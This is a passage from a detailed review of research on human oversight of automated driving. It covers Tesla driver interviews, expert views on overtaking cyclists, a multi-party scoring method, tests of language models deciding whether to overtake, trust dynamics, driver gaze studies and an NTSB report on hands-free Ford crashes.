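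The researchers also applied the test inconsistently. R076's car stayed in the left lane after it had become a turning lane, then drove straight on. They write that the feature was "still functioning as intended" because it kept the car in the lane, yet they coded the episode as a failure. R076's fear may have made it look like a failure to them.

The researchers coded R061's sun-blinded camera as a failure, but they also note that Tesla's manual warns of interference from the weather. A feature that fails in a way its manual predicts is, in a sense, working as described. By that test, a maker could improve a car's score by listing more failures in the manual, without improving the car.

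### Why no driver felt safe when a feature failed

The 2024 study by Suryana and colleagues found 15 positive mentions where the car had not done what the driver wanted. A later study of the same interviews found no driver who felt safe when a feature failed, but the two studies counted different things as failure.

In the 2024 study, the car counted as failing if it didn't do what the driver expected in ordinary driving. For example, R087's car was slow to brake for a stop sign, and R074's picked a surprising lane. Neither case would count as a failure in the 2025 study, because none of its four features is meant to stop at signs or choose lanes.

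R050 complained that a limit on acceleration during lane changes might be safe by the textbook but "does not match up with the way that humans drive". In the 2024 study, this counts as a driver feeling unsafe about a car that didn't track the driver's reason. But if the limit had been one of the features tested in 2025, and Tesla had described it on its website, the researchers would presumably have classed it as a working feature that felt unsafe.

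The 2025 study has a more serious problem in how it measures the driver's expectations. The researchers use the driver's feelings as a "proxy" for whether the car met those expectations, so a plus for the driver's expectations in their summary of results means only that the driver felt safe or trusted the feature. They have no way to record a driver who felt safe although the car didn't do what she expected. By this measure, R087's late stop would have counted as tracking R087's reasons. The study therefore can't show whether drivers' feelings match how well the car tracks their reasons.

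The researchers argue in their defence that people may find even a technically safe system unpredictable or unreliable, in which case it doesn't meet their expectations. This is true, and unease often means that the car has missed something the driver wanted. But drivers also feel safe for other reasons, such as being able to take over easily.

The researchers judged whether drivers felt safe separately from whether a feature matched Tesla's description, so the study could still have found drivers who felt safe although a feature had fallen short. It found none, which is weak evidence that such cases are uncommon. Drivers can only report failures they notice, and noticing that the emergency brakes haven't worked is frightening. If a blind-spot monitor misses a car that the driver never comes close to hitting, she goes on feeling safe and has no failure to report. Feeling safe while a feature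 fails is probably the most worrying combination, and interviews are a poor way to find it.

The result also depends on a few debatable codings. R078 said that Autopilot takes care of 99 percent of driving and called the false alarms annoying. The researchers coded this as a negative perception of safety and trust. Another coder might have decided that R078 was irritated but felt safe enough, and that one change would have produced the missing combination. Suryana and colleagues recommend that future studies check whether different coders agree.

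### What an independent measure would need

To test whether a driver's feelings match tracking, researchers would have to learn what she wants the car to do without inferring it from those feelings. The best time to ask her is before the car acts. In a simulator, they could pause the scene as the car approaches a row of parked vehicles and ask how much room she would leave. If they ask afterwards, a driver who has just had a fright may say that she expected something else all along.

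Researchers would also need a record of what the car did, including its speed, its distance from other vehicles and what its sensors detected, preferably with video. They could use it to distinguish phantom braking from braking for a real hazard that the driver missed, and to find failures that no driver noticed. The people who judge the car's behaviour from this record shouldn't see the driver's safety ratings, which may influence them. The maker's specification would need to include numbers, such as the distance at which a warning should sound.

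Vehicle data can't replace asking the driver. A log could show that R006's car braked for a vehicle 200 metres away, but not that R006 didn't want it to. In his dissertation, Suryana similarly concludes from simulator experiments that vehicle and driving data can capture some aspects of tracking in particular events. He adds that behaviour alone can't establish whether the tracing condition is met.

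### What makes a correct manoeuvre feel risky

Researchers who study perceived risk avoid some of these problems because they control what the car does. For the dissertation *Driver's perceived risk in relation to automated vehicle behaviour*, researchers created 105 motorway events in which vehicles merged, braked hard or changed lanes, and systematically varied the vehicles' relative speed and distance. They collected risk ratings through an online survey, trained neural networks to predict the ratings, and used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each input contributed to the predictions. Inputs describing how the car and its neighbours moved relative to each other were particularly important.

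This helps explain how a car can follow its specification and still feel dangerous. If a driver's sense of risk depends heavily on how quickly a gap is closing, perfect lane centring won't reassure her much. Still, the participants were answering an online survey and were in no danger, and the events were all on motorways, so the results may not carry over to R041's parked cars. SHAP also explains what the network's predictions depended on, which may not be quite what worried the participants.

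How long the feeling lasts may matter too. He, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* that a single score for a whole ride can't distinguish a brief spike of fear from a long spell of unease. They use ratings of separate clips to infer how perceived risk rises and falls over time. R006's sudden braking and R041's drive past a row of parked cars could get the same overall score, but a maker would fix the first by changing when and how hard the car brakes, and the second by having it leave more room beside parked cars. The inferred risk curves are estimates, because nobody rated every moment directly.

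Other interviews give more examples of drivers' reactions to the car's timing and speed. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2025), in *Disuse of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS)*, interviewed 35 Americans who had used adaptive cruise control and lane keeping together for more than six months. P21 was uneasy when the car waited until the last moment to change lanes for an exit, and thought it waited because it could change lanes quickly. P14 felt that the car took curved off-ramps too fast. P30's Tesla pulled out at a junction ahead of an approaching car that P30 would have waited for. P30 said that the Tesla didn't cut the other driver off and that it "was not a dangerous situation", but that the Tesla drove more aggressively than P30 would have.

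Other participants found the car too timid. P4 got nervous at four-way stops because the car was slower than a human and might upset the people waiting. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite research that drivers prefer different driving styles in different situations, so making the car gentler everywhere wouldn't satisfy them. Braking earlier wouldn't satisfy every driver either. Suryana and colleagues suggest that emergency braking could start earlier because drivers prefer it, but R006 complained that the car braked far too early.

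### Drivers who switch the system off

A driver who dislikes how the car behaves can stop using the automation. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios distinguish disengagement, which is switching a system off for a particular situation, from disuse, a longer-term choice to avoid it. They use "disuse" for both because they think repeated disengagements can add up to complete avoidance. This is plausible, but they interviewed each driver only once, so they couldn't observe it.

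Perceived risk is one reason drivers switch off automation. In one study, drivers overrode partial automation when they perceived high risk, for example when another vehicle cut in at short distance. Some participants in a later study, which cites the first, had reasons that had little to do with danger. P33 turned off Full Self-Driving because other drivers might think P33 was driving that way. P32 took over when running late because the car drove too slowly and carefully by default.

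Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios treat disuse mainly as a loss because, they argue, these systems generally detect and respond to hazards better than human drivers. Suryana and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Cicchino which found that emergency braking and collision warning significantly reduce front-to-rear crashes. A driver who switched these features off because she was tired of false alarms would probably be less safe.

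However, the drivers in these interviews mostly talked about switching off adaptive cruise control, lane keeping or Full Self-Driving, and they often had good reason to. P9 didn't use adaptive cruise control on short city blocks because it doesn't detect stop signs. P25 had to take over quickly when the car began driving into a construction area. Both decisions look like calibrated trust, since a Level 2 driver is supposed to know where the system is weak and turn it off there.

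We can't tell from the interviews how common each reason is, because the researchers deliberately didn't count how many people gave it. They also required more than six months' experience, which probably excluded people who hated the system and gave up in the first week. A maker that counts disengagements without asking drivers about them would know how often they happen but not why, so it couldn't distinguish P9's stop signs, P25's construction area and P33's embarrassment.

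## Other people's reasons that a driver's comfort does not reveal

In an online video, a Tesla running FSD Beta comes up behind a slow cyclist on a road with double solid yellow lines, which it may not cross. The opposite lane is empty, but the car stays behind him. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, built a test around this scene because the people involved want different things from the car. The driver wants to reach her destination. The cyclist wants enough room and doesn't want a car following him closely for half a minute. The policymaker responsible for the yellow lines wants cars to stay on their own side.

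Suppose the car squeezes past the cyclist, partly over the line. The driver may be comfortable with this, but her comfort shows at most that the car acted in line with the reasons she had in mind. Drivers sometimes worry on other people's behalf, as R006 did about the driver behind, but a driver who doesn't may not have thought about the cyclist. TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* points out that a system can be under meaningful human control with respect to some of the relevant people and still produce results that society at large finds morally unacceptable.

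### Reasons that move a driver and reasons that justify an action

The word "reason" can mean two things. A motivating reason is a consideration that a person believes she is acting on, such as being late for work. A justifying reason, which philosophers usually call a normative reason, counts for or against an action whether or not anyone acts on it. The chance that a child will step out from behind a parked van is a justifying reason to slow down, even if the driver never thinks of it. Both kinds of reason can be closely or distantly connected to a single movement of the car.

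The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern justifying reasons. Baum, Kiener and colleagues adopt his view in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) and hold that a system that responds only to whatever happens to motivate its user is not under meaningful control in the theory's sense.

This answer includes the cyclist again, but it creates a problem that Veluwenkamp himself raises in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022). On some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, justifying reasons are agent-neutral. If passing wide would spare a cyclist an injury, everybody has a reason to want the car to pass wide. A car that does so responds to a good reason, but not one that belongs to the driver, the maker or the lawmaker in particular. Tracking was supposed to help establish who should answer for the car, and a reason that belongs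 to everyone can't do that. Veluwenkamp concludes that the theory is incompatible with agent-neutral accounts of reasons if tracking plays an important part in assigning responsibility, and he offers its defenders three ways forward.

Baum and colleagues reply that people have many of their reasons because of their roles. Their main example is a research leader whose AI agent handles her correspondence. She has a reason to make time for her students because she supervises them, even if helping students is good from anyone's point of view. A system that tracks this reason tracks *her* reason, so she can answer for it.

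Baum and colleagues write about AI agents in general and mention cars only as an illustration, but their reply applies fairly well to driving. Somebody who drives takes on duties towards other road users, so the cyclist's safety gives the driver a reason that a bystander may not have to the same degree. Baum and colleagues accept that the reply limits the theory to cases where somebody occupies a role and the system tracks that person's reasons. The cyclist hasn't delegated anything to the car, so his reasons would count only through the duties of the driver, the maker or the lawmaker. He would probably say that he has a claim to some room regardless of anyone else's role.

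People who agree on which reasons count may still be unable to say what the car should do. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that this "reasons underdetermination" is a challenge for both tracking and tracing. If the reasons for waiting behind the cyclist and for passing don't settle what the car should do, an engineer told to track the relevant reasons still won't know which to choose.

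### Cars that speed or roll through stop signs

A driver might like her car to exceed the speed limit because she enjoys arriving early. The car tracks her reason perfectly if motivating reasons are the ones that count. If justifying reasons count instead, her enjoyment has some weight, but probably not much compared with the risk to a pedestrian.

However, the justified action isn't always the legal one. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. One of them, an American safety consultant, thought that a car should match the speed of surrounding traffic, even above the posted limit, when keeping to the limit would increase the risk. On this view, speeding may be justified when keeping up with motorway traffic but not on an empty residential street, even though the driver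 could feel equally comfortable in both situations.

Tesla's FSD Beta once let drivers choose driving styles in which the car could illegally roll through a stop sign. In 2022, Tesla recalled the cars and disabled the behaviour with a firmware update. Suryana and colleagues cite this update in their scoring paper when they ask whether a car should stop fully at a junction with no other vehicles or pedestrians present.

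A driver who had chosen this style and liked it would have had no complaint, and the car would have done what its maker designed it to do. The car could therefore have passed both tests in the 2025 interview study, neither of which covers what the lawmaker wanted.

There seem to be good reasons for an automated car to stop fully at a stop sign, even when the junction looks empty. The sign also protects people whom an approaching driver hasn't seen, and the car's sensors may miss a cyclist. A software setting applies in every car that uses it, so it has a much wider effect than one driver's habit. The driver's wish to save a few seconds is a weak reason against stopping. Still, many human drivers make rolling stops, which endanger nobody when the junction really is empty. The recall shows that traffic law prevailed over the driver's choice, but it doesn't prove that a rolling stop is wrong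 at every empty junction.

### What 18 experts thought the car should consider

If drivers' feelings can't show whether a car responds to the right reasons, researchers need another way to find out what those reasons are. The expert study asked people who work on automated vehicles, and its stated aim was to find justifying reasons.

Of the 35 experts contacted, 18 took part, 12 from academia and six from industry. They worked through an online questionnaire while a researcher mostly listened. They first said what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. Then they watched an edited clip of a car behind a cyclist on a road with double yellow lines. In the accompanying story, the passenger has an important meeting and will be on time only if the car keeps up its speed. The cyclist is riding at half the car's speed, and the opposite lane is empty.

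The researchers sorted the answers to the first part into 13 kinds of reason and noted whose reasons they were. Some are predictable, such as safety, obeying the law and comfort. Others would rarely come up in an interview about how safe a driver feels. An expert on public perception wanted cars to treat everyone equally regardless of wealth. One consultant included animals among those the car should protect, and another wanted smoother driving to cut emissions.

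The experts disagreed more about the clip. Those who predicted that the car would stay behind mostly cited the law and safety. Others predicted that it would overtake, and several of them expected the human driver to take control to do so. Experts on both sides cited safety. One thought that staying behind avoided a risky manoeuvre, while another thought that it disrupted traffic and so created risk.

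Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from these answers. Safety always comes first. When strictly obeying the law conflicts with comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should do the practical thing if that is fully safe. The car should obey the law by default, but it may depart from it within careful limits when higher-priority values require this.

The evidence for the second and third guidelines is thin. The questions about the clip asked what would happen and why, and only some experts also said what the car *should* do. The text names six who favoured overtaking and one, the only participant with a background in law, who favoured following. The paper's discussion also describes one of the six as an advocate of strict rule-following on principle, which is hard to reconcile with the results. The study also asked experts to speak about cyclists and policymakers but did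 not recruit people in either capacity. Interviews with twenty cyclists might have produced a different list, or at least a different order.

In the questionnaire, the experts also ranked the passenger, the cyclist and the policymaker by the importance of their intentions. The paper leaves those rankings for future work, but the next method depends on them.

### Scoring a manoeuvre for three people

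The scoring method takes a set of possible paths for the car and calculates how well each one serves each person. In the published test, the road is seven metres wide with a limit of 30 km/h, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h, and nothing is coming the other way. At each moment, every person's score lies between 0 and 1:

- The policymaker's score is 1 while the car stays on its own side. Beyond the centre line, it falls by about 18 percent with each metre.
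- The driver's score is 1 until she has spent too long close behind the cyclist. After that, it falls by about 18 percent with each second.
- The cyclist's score combines two numbers, one for how close the car is and one for how long it has been too close. The method multiplies them, so a bad result on either gives a low score.

The 18 percent comes from the formula. A car that is *x* metres over the line gets a policymaker's score of e^(−0.2*x*), and the other scores use the same constant of 0.2. The method averages each person's score over the whole path, multiplies it by that person's weight, and adds up the results:

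Total = B × (weight₁ × policymaker + weight₂ × driver + weight₃ × cyclist)

The weights add up to 1. The balance factor B equals 1 when everyone has the same weight and 0 when anyone has a weight of zero.

Suryana and colleagues compared four paths, three in which the vehicle overtook the cyclist with a small, medium or large gap, and one in which it stayed behind. When all parties had equal weight, the small-gap overtake scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Giving the policymaker more weight favoured staying behind, and giving the cyclist more weight favoured the large gap.

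The table below shows how this happens in a simplified example that leaves out the averaging over time and the balance factor. The policymaker's scores come from the published formula, with the car half a metre over the line in the close pass and a metre and a half over it in the wide pass. The driver's and cyclist's scores are invented.

| | Stay behind | Pass close | Pass wide | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
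| Policymaker's score | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.74 | |
| Driver's score | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.85 | |
| Cyclist's score | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | |
| **Equal weights** | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.76 | Pass close |
| **Driver 60%, others 20% each** | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.80 | Pass close |
| **Cyclist 60%, others 20% each** | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.74 | Pass wide |
| **Policymaker 60%, others 20% each** | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.75 | Pass close |
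| **Policymaker 90%, others 5% each** | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.74 | Stay behind |

For the cyclist-heavy weighting, the wide pass scores 0.2 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.74. The policymaker needs just over 80 percent of the weight before staying behind scores higher than the wide pass, because the formula gives only a small penalty for crossing a solid line. Being a full metre over the line lowers the policymaker's score no more than one extra second of waiting lowers the driver's. Averaging over the whole path reduces the penalty for a brief crossing even further.

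The researchers acknowledge that some people, such as the police, may see obeying the law as all or nothing. If any crossing scores 0 in the example, staying behind scores highest even with equal weights, at 0.53 against 0.52 for the wide pass and 0.48 for the close one. The choice of formula can therefore matter as much as the weights, but it is much less visible to people outside the design team.

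The balance factor is meant to discourage designers from ignoring anyone, but it depends only on the weights. It therefore multiplies every path's score by the same number and can't change which path scores highest under a given weighting. If somebody's weight is 0, every path scores 0 and the method can't choose between them. The paper also reports a factor of 0.487 for weights of 60, 20 and 20 percent, but its formula gives about 0.40.

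A companion paper, *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), avoids one weakness of adding up scores by setting a minimum for each person. The car looks for a new path when anyone's score falls below their minimum. With a minimum of 0.6 for everyone, only the wide pass in the table is acceptable. The close pass fails because a satisfied driver can no longer make up for an uncomfortable cyclist. This seems closer to what tracking several people's reasons should mean, but somebody still has to choose the minimums, and sometimes no path will meet everyone's.

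The scoring method exposes conflicts and lets a regulator see what a designer has assumed. It can't show which weights are right, as the researchers accept. They tested it only in simulation, with one car and one cyclist, and no real cyclist or policymaker has confirmed that the scores match what they want.

### CARE-Drive

Scoring needs a list of possible paths to compare, which some newer driving software doesn't provide. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, by changing the situation and checking whether the model's answer changes. This suits the tracking condition, which also depends on what a system would do in other circumstances.

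The researchers gave each model a simulated view of the cyclist scene, a description of speeds and distances, and an instruction to choose between overtaking and staying behind. Some instructions also included the 13 kinds of reason from the expert study and a rule that avoiding physical harm always comes first. The researchers used three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, now an old model, and repeated each test 30 times.

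Without the list of reasons, no model overtook. With it, the full GPT-4.1 overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when the researchers also told it to reason step by step or to compare the two options. The smallest version overtook in 11 runs at most. The researchers then took the setup that best matched the experts' preference for overtaking and tested it with an oncoming car in 120 combinations of circumstances. The table gives their statistical estimates of how each change affected the model's choice.

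| Situation | Estimated chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Baseline: oncoming car 1.7 seconds from collision, nobody behind, no hurry, 12 seconds behind the cyclist, no limit on the explanation | 12.4% |
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds from collision | 74.3% |
| Another vehicle behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds behind the cyclist | 11.9% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

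The model responded sensibly to the oncoming car and overtook more often when somebody was waiting behind. The time spent behind the cyclist made no significant difference, although a longer wait should matter to both the cyclist and the driver.

A passenger's hurry made the model less likely to overtake, which the researchers didn't expect. This was a mistake if the model should respond to motivating reasons, but it may have been right if only justifying reasons count, because being late is a poor excuse for crossing a solid line towards an oncoming car. CARE-Drive can show that a reason changed the decision, but someone has to decide beforehand how that reason should change it.

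The effect of the explanation limit is more worrying. Limiting the length of the model's answer almost eliminated overtaking in these tests, but on an empty road it made overtaking more common, at 97 percent of runs against 77 percent without the limit. The length of an answer is nobody's reason for overtaking or staying behind, so a car whose decisions depended on it would be hard to describe as reliably tracking anyone's reasons.

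According to the abstract, the method assesses whether human reasons "causally influence" decisions, but according to the discussion, it makes no causal claims. The evidence probably supports a limited causal claim. Adding the list of 13 reasons clearly changed the model's answers, since the instructions were otherwise identical. But the reasons were always included together, so we can't tell which ones mattered. The list may also have worked simply by giving the model permission to break a rule, and a comparison with a differently worded permission would have helped to rule this out.

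The expert benchmark is also weaker than Suryana and colleagues suggest. They say that a clear majority of experts recommended overtaking, but the expert study names only six of 18 who did. They also chose the setup because it agreed with that recommendation, so the agreement isn't independent evidence that the model reasons well.

Response time is a further obstacle. With an oncoming car and no limit on the explanation's length, the chosen setup took almost 20 seconds to answer, and by then the traffic would have changed completely. The researchers used short explanations when they connected the model to a simulated car. The simulated car overtook when the road was clear and stayed behind when another car was coming. But with short explanations, the model hardly ever overtook in front of an oncoming car at any distance, so this test doesn't show that a moving car would respond to the size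 of the gap.

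## How trust reduces readiness to take over

When a Level 2 car is about to crowd a cyclist or hit a barrier, the driver has to notice and take over. But the better the car usually drives, the less closely many drivers watch it. Although still responsible for the car, R016 admitted in the Delft interviews to no longer paying full attention on familiar roads and highways, having "gotten comfortable with it over time".

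### From good driving to a slow response

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about the "ironies of automation", an argument that Suryana and colleagues summarise in their 2025 study. Automation can make operators less engaged and too dependent on the machine, and it can erode the manual skills they need when it fails. A more reliable machine can make this worse because people become less vigilant.

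A driver would probably trust a car's automation more after it handled a long stretch of motorway without a mistake. Watching the road takes effort and she keeps finding nothing wrong, so she would watch it less. If the automation then made an error without warning her, she would have to look up and work out what was happening before she could take over. At 70 mph, the car would travel about 31 metres for each second this took.

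R062 described something close to a loss of skill. After getting used to a car that kept its lane so well, R062 felt that driving with the automation off was like learning to drive all over again.

Trust may not be the only reason drivers become less ready to take over. Suryana and colleagues also cite Young and Stanton's 2002 idea of "mental underload", that people have less attention available when a task demands too little of them. If so, even a driver who distrusts her car could lose attention on an empty motorway. Correcting a driver's beliefs about the car won't help much if she is bored.

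### A model of trust during one drive

In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) tried to describe how trust changes during a single drive, and when this makes a driver switch the automation on or off. Sixteen people aged 19 to 31 drove a Level 3 car through a simulated city, where roadworks forced them to merge into the left lane. They could use the automation or drive themselves. At junctions, the researchers paused the simulation and asked them to rate their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload. The researchers didn't tell them that the automation could complete the whole route without an error.

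The model updates each rating once a second. For trust, the formula is:

Trust next second = *a* × trust now + *b* × roadworks + *c*

"Roadworks" is 1 inside a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The number *a* sets how much trust carries over from one second to the next, *b* is the effect of roadworks, and *c* is a constant. Perceived risk and workload have formulas of the same kind. The model assumes that a driver uses the automation if her trust or workload is above her personal threshold for it, or if her perceived risk is below her threshold for it.

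This example uses invented numbers and measures trust on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose *a* is 0.98, *b* is −0.004, *c* is 0.014 and the driver's trust threshold is 0.65. On an ordinary road her trust settles at 0.70, because 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.014 = 0.70. In roadworks it falls towards 0.50 and crosses the threshold after 15 seconds. She then switches the automation off, unless low perceived risk or a high workload keeps her using it. If the roadworks last 30 seconds, her trust takes about another 30 seconds to rise back above the threshold.

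Among the participants whom the model fitted well, trust typically changed most slowly and perceived risk most quickly. Roadworks tended to lower trust and raise the other two measures. This suggests that drivers can have a sudden fright without losing much of the trust they have built up.

Jeevanandam and Jain also found that *c* was usually positive. They interpret this as a steady rise in trust over time, but the formula doesn't support that. They only allowed values of *a* below 1, so *c* must be positive for trust to stay above zero on an ordinary road. In the example, *c* is positive and trust stays at 0.70 indefinitely. The limit on *a* would also explain why *c* was positive for perceived risk and workload, since it would be surprising for these to rise alongside trust in a car that never makes a mistake.

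The model's results are also mixed. It closely matched the ratings for nine of the 16 participants, and for 13 participants it predicted whether the automation was on with more than 80 percent accuracy. But 80 percent is easy to reach when people rarely switch the automation on or off. For one participant, the model scored almost 90 percent without predicting a single change. When the researchers fitted the model to the first half of the drive for seven participants and tested it on the second half, its accuracy exceeded 80 percent for four of them and fell below 50 percent for two.

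In this model, "reliance" only means that the automation is on, whether the driver is watching the road closely or reading billboards. The model therefore helps explain when people use automation, but it doesn't test whether trust makes them watch the road less.

### What Tesla drivers said about their readiness

The interviews say more about watching. In the half of their 2025 study that deals with tracing, Suryana and colleagues examined whether drivers were in a position to answer for the car. They chose the driver as the responsible person because Tesla does, and they took their criteria from Tesla's instructions:

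- Knowledge: the driver should stay alert and keep both hands on the wheel.
- Capability: she should be able to take corrective action.
- Moral awareness: she should maintain responsibility for operating the car.

The interviewers had asked about most of this directly, so the researchers could read the answers line by line without a keyword search. They grouped the answers into themes and kept those that at least five drivers mentioned. The table shows how many drivers mentioned each theme in the 99 interviews. A driver could mention several themes. "Depends on the mode" means the answer differed between Autopilot and FSD Beta.

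| Criterion | Theme | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: hands on the wheel | Both hands | 39 |
| | One hand | 13 |
| | Depends on the mode | 16 |
| Knowledge: staying alert | Observing the surroundings | 17 |
| | Highway driving | 7 |
| | Depends on the mode | 26 |
| Capability: corrective action | Control over the steering wheel | 19 |
| | Control over the pedals | 10 |
| | Depends on the mode | 28 |
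| Moral awareness | Agrees to maintain control and responsibility | 19 |

These numbers count the drivers who mentioned each theme, so they aren't rates of compliance. Thirty-nine drivers mentioned keeping both hands on the wheel, but the other 60 may have done so too. The interviewers encouraged drivers to skip questions they had already answered, and the table leaves out any theme that fewer than five drivers mentioned. The 19 in the last row is especially easy to misread. The question about responsibility isn't in the published list, and the researchers inferred from drivers' answers that it had come up. They found no theme of drivers rejecting responsibility.

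The driving mode (Autopilot or FSD Beta) was the most common theme for both alertness and corrective action, and drivers generally said they were less ready to take over with Autopilot. Asked about keeping hands on the wheel at all times, R033 answered, "Autopilot no, FSD beta yes." R017 was always ready to take over from FSD Beta but relaxed a little with Autopilot when nothing much was happening nearby. On an empty highway, R045 sometimes looked at the scenery or a passenger for longer than would be possible when driving by hand.

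### Weaker tracing where confidence was higher

Drivers generally trusted Autopilot more than FSD Beta. They tended to use Autopilot on highways, where it seemed stable, and they were warier of FSD Beta in cities. Because they trusted Autopilot more, they supervised it less closely, and the tracing condition was weaker when they used it.

R048 linked trust to being less ready to take over, without being prompted with the theory. R048 felt "definitely less prepared on autopilot", trusted it more, and said it had never done as much wrong. R078 keeps both feet back from the pedals, except where R078 trusts the car less or traffic is heavy.

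A strength of these comparisons is that the same person describes both systems, so the difference can't be explained by careful people choosing FSD Beta and careless people choosing Autopilot. But the road usually changed along with the system. A city street with pedestrians and parked cars requires attention however much a driver trusts the software, while a straight highway requires little. Suryana and colleagues describe an "inverse relationship" between confidence and readiness, but they didn't measure either one on a scale, so the interviews can't separate the effect of trust from the effect of the road.

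It may also be partly sensible to watch a more reliable system less. Suppose one system makes a tenth as many dangerous mistakes as another, and its relaxed driver misses five times as large a share of them. That driver still misses only half as many mistakes. These numbers are invented, and none of these studies measured the real ones. Autopilot drivers were less likely than FSD Beta drivers to be ready for the rare mistakes they had agreed to handle, but this doesn't prove that Autopilot was more dangerous.

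Nearly everyone who talked about responsibility accepted it. "The responsibility is definitely mine," said R032. R072 saw this responsibility as a reason to stay vigilant, which is how Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hoped tracing would work. R067 took a more legal view and expected that blaming Autopilot for a crash would fail in court. The researchers count both views as moral awareness, although knowing that a court will blame you is not quite the same as accepting that you deserve it.

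Drivers accepted responsibility more consistently than they stayed ready to take over, which is unsurprising because staying ready takes effort on every trip, while accepting responsibility takes none on an ordinary day. Some knew the rules well but kept a hand on the wheel mainly to satisfy the car's sensor, and a few admitted to bypassing the sensor check.

The criteria also leave out a requirement that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set for tracing, that a person understands what the system can do. A driver could keep both hands on the wheel, stay alert and accept all the blame without knowing that her car may ignore a stopped vehicle. Because Suryana and colleagues took the criteria from Tesla's instructions, they mostly tested whether drivers knew and followed the rules, not whether Tesla had given them enough information to supervise the car well.

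### Where drivers look

People are bad at reporting their own inattention, so it helps to record their eye movements. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) put 34 drivers wearing eye-tracking glasses in a modified Peugeot in front of a panoramic screen. The simulated Level 3 car took them through towns, roadworks and a traffic jam, and they handed over and took back control several times. They had no films or games to distract them.

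The drivers looked consistently at the road when they drove by hand, but spent longer looking at a tablet beside them when the automation drove. They may have been using the tablet to supervise the car, since it displayed the speed limit, upcoming roadworks and how well the car could perceive its surroundings. But a driver can't rely on the tablet to reveal a hazard that the car has failed to detect.

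Cai and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues, in which drivers directed 41.2 percent of their gaze at the road during automated driving and 75.4 percent during manual driving. When the car asked them to take over, the share of their gaze on the instruments rose to 40 percent, then fell below 30 percent once they were driving again. Even with a warning, drivers gave part of their attention to the dashboard when they needed to understand the road.

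The cars in both studies requested takeovers. A driver who expects a request can more reasonably look away than a Level 2 driver, who may never get one, so the 41.2 percent figure is probably a poor guide to how Tesla or Ford owners behave. There is some evidence that simpler systems have a similar effect. In a 2013 study by Llaneras and colleagues, which Cai and colleagues cite, people paid less attention to the road when several automated functions assisted them than when they had a simpler system.

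A change in gaze between manual and automated driving doesn't show that trust caused it. To show that, researchers need to compare drivers who trust the same automation to different degrees. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work by Brown and Galster, who found that people with more trust tend to monitor less. For the final step, Jeevanandam and Jain cite a 2023 study by Pan and colleagues as evidence that drivers who trust the automation too much tend to take over badly. Each step in the argument has some support, but the evidence comes from different drivers in different cars. A study that followed the same drivers for months and recorded their trust, glances and takeovers together would be more convincing.

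### Drivers who say that automation makes them more alert

Several Tesla drivers reported the opposite effect. R075 mostly looks straight ahead when driving by hand but watches all the mirrors with Autopilot on. R085 feels more aware of the surrounding cars when not "micromanaging" the driving. R027 thought automation let drivers look further down the road and get less tired, but conceded that they still get distracted at times.

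Lane keeping plausibly frees some of a driver's attention, because the driver no longer has to make the many small corrections that keep a car centred. Suryana and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Miller and Boyle, who found that drivers had a higher workload without lane keeping.

But drivers with attention to spare may pay less of it to the task that the car has taken over. R044 trusts Full Self-Driving to stay in its lane and so doesn't "pay as close attention to where I am in the lane". R062 no longer thinks about the lane and looks ahead for other hazards instead. A driver like R062 may be quicker than most to spot a stopped lorry but slower to notice the car drifting towards a barrier. Asking whether automation makes drivers "more alert" overall may therefore miss this difference.

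We should also be a little sceptical of these reports, because the participants liked the technology enough to join Tesla forums and may have been reluctant to tell a researcher that they had become worse at watching the road. Researchers could easily check R075's claim about the mirrors with an eye tracker.

Other drivers are alert because they don't trust the car. R081 prepares to intervene more than when driving by hand, because "someone else" is driving and isn't very good at it. Professional safety drivers, who supervise automated cars on the road, seem to do something similar. Mukherjee and colleagues cite interviews by Chu and colleagues with 26 of them, who had learned to steer or brake in anticipation, take over early and share tips about the car's faults. Their software was defective, so their vigilance fits Bainbridge's argument fairly well.

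Trust and preparation can also go together. In an older study of Tesla forum discussions, which the researchers described on a London School of Economics (LSE) blog, the most trusting drivers knew that Autopilot was imperfect. They had learned how it behaved in different situations and planned what to do in each. Drivers with less trust stressed the need for alertness but felt less sure of when the car would surprise them. The most trusting drivers seem to have had calibrated trust, or at least believed they did. They trusted both the car and their own ability to handle it, and a survey question about "trust in Autopilot" would probably not distinguish the two.

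### Two crashes in hands-free Fords

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US accidents, covers two crashes from early 2024. In both, BlueCruise was steering a Ford Mustang Mach-E. The system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. For one of the crashes, the NTSB had unusually direct evidence of what the driver was looking at beforehand.

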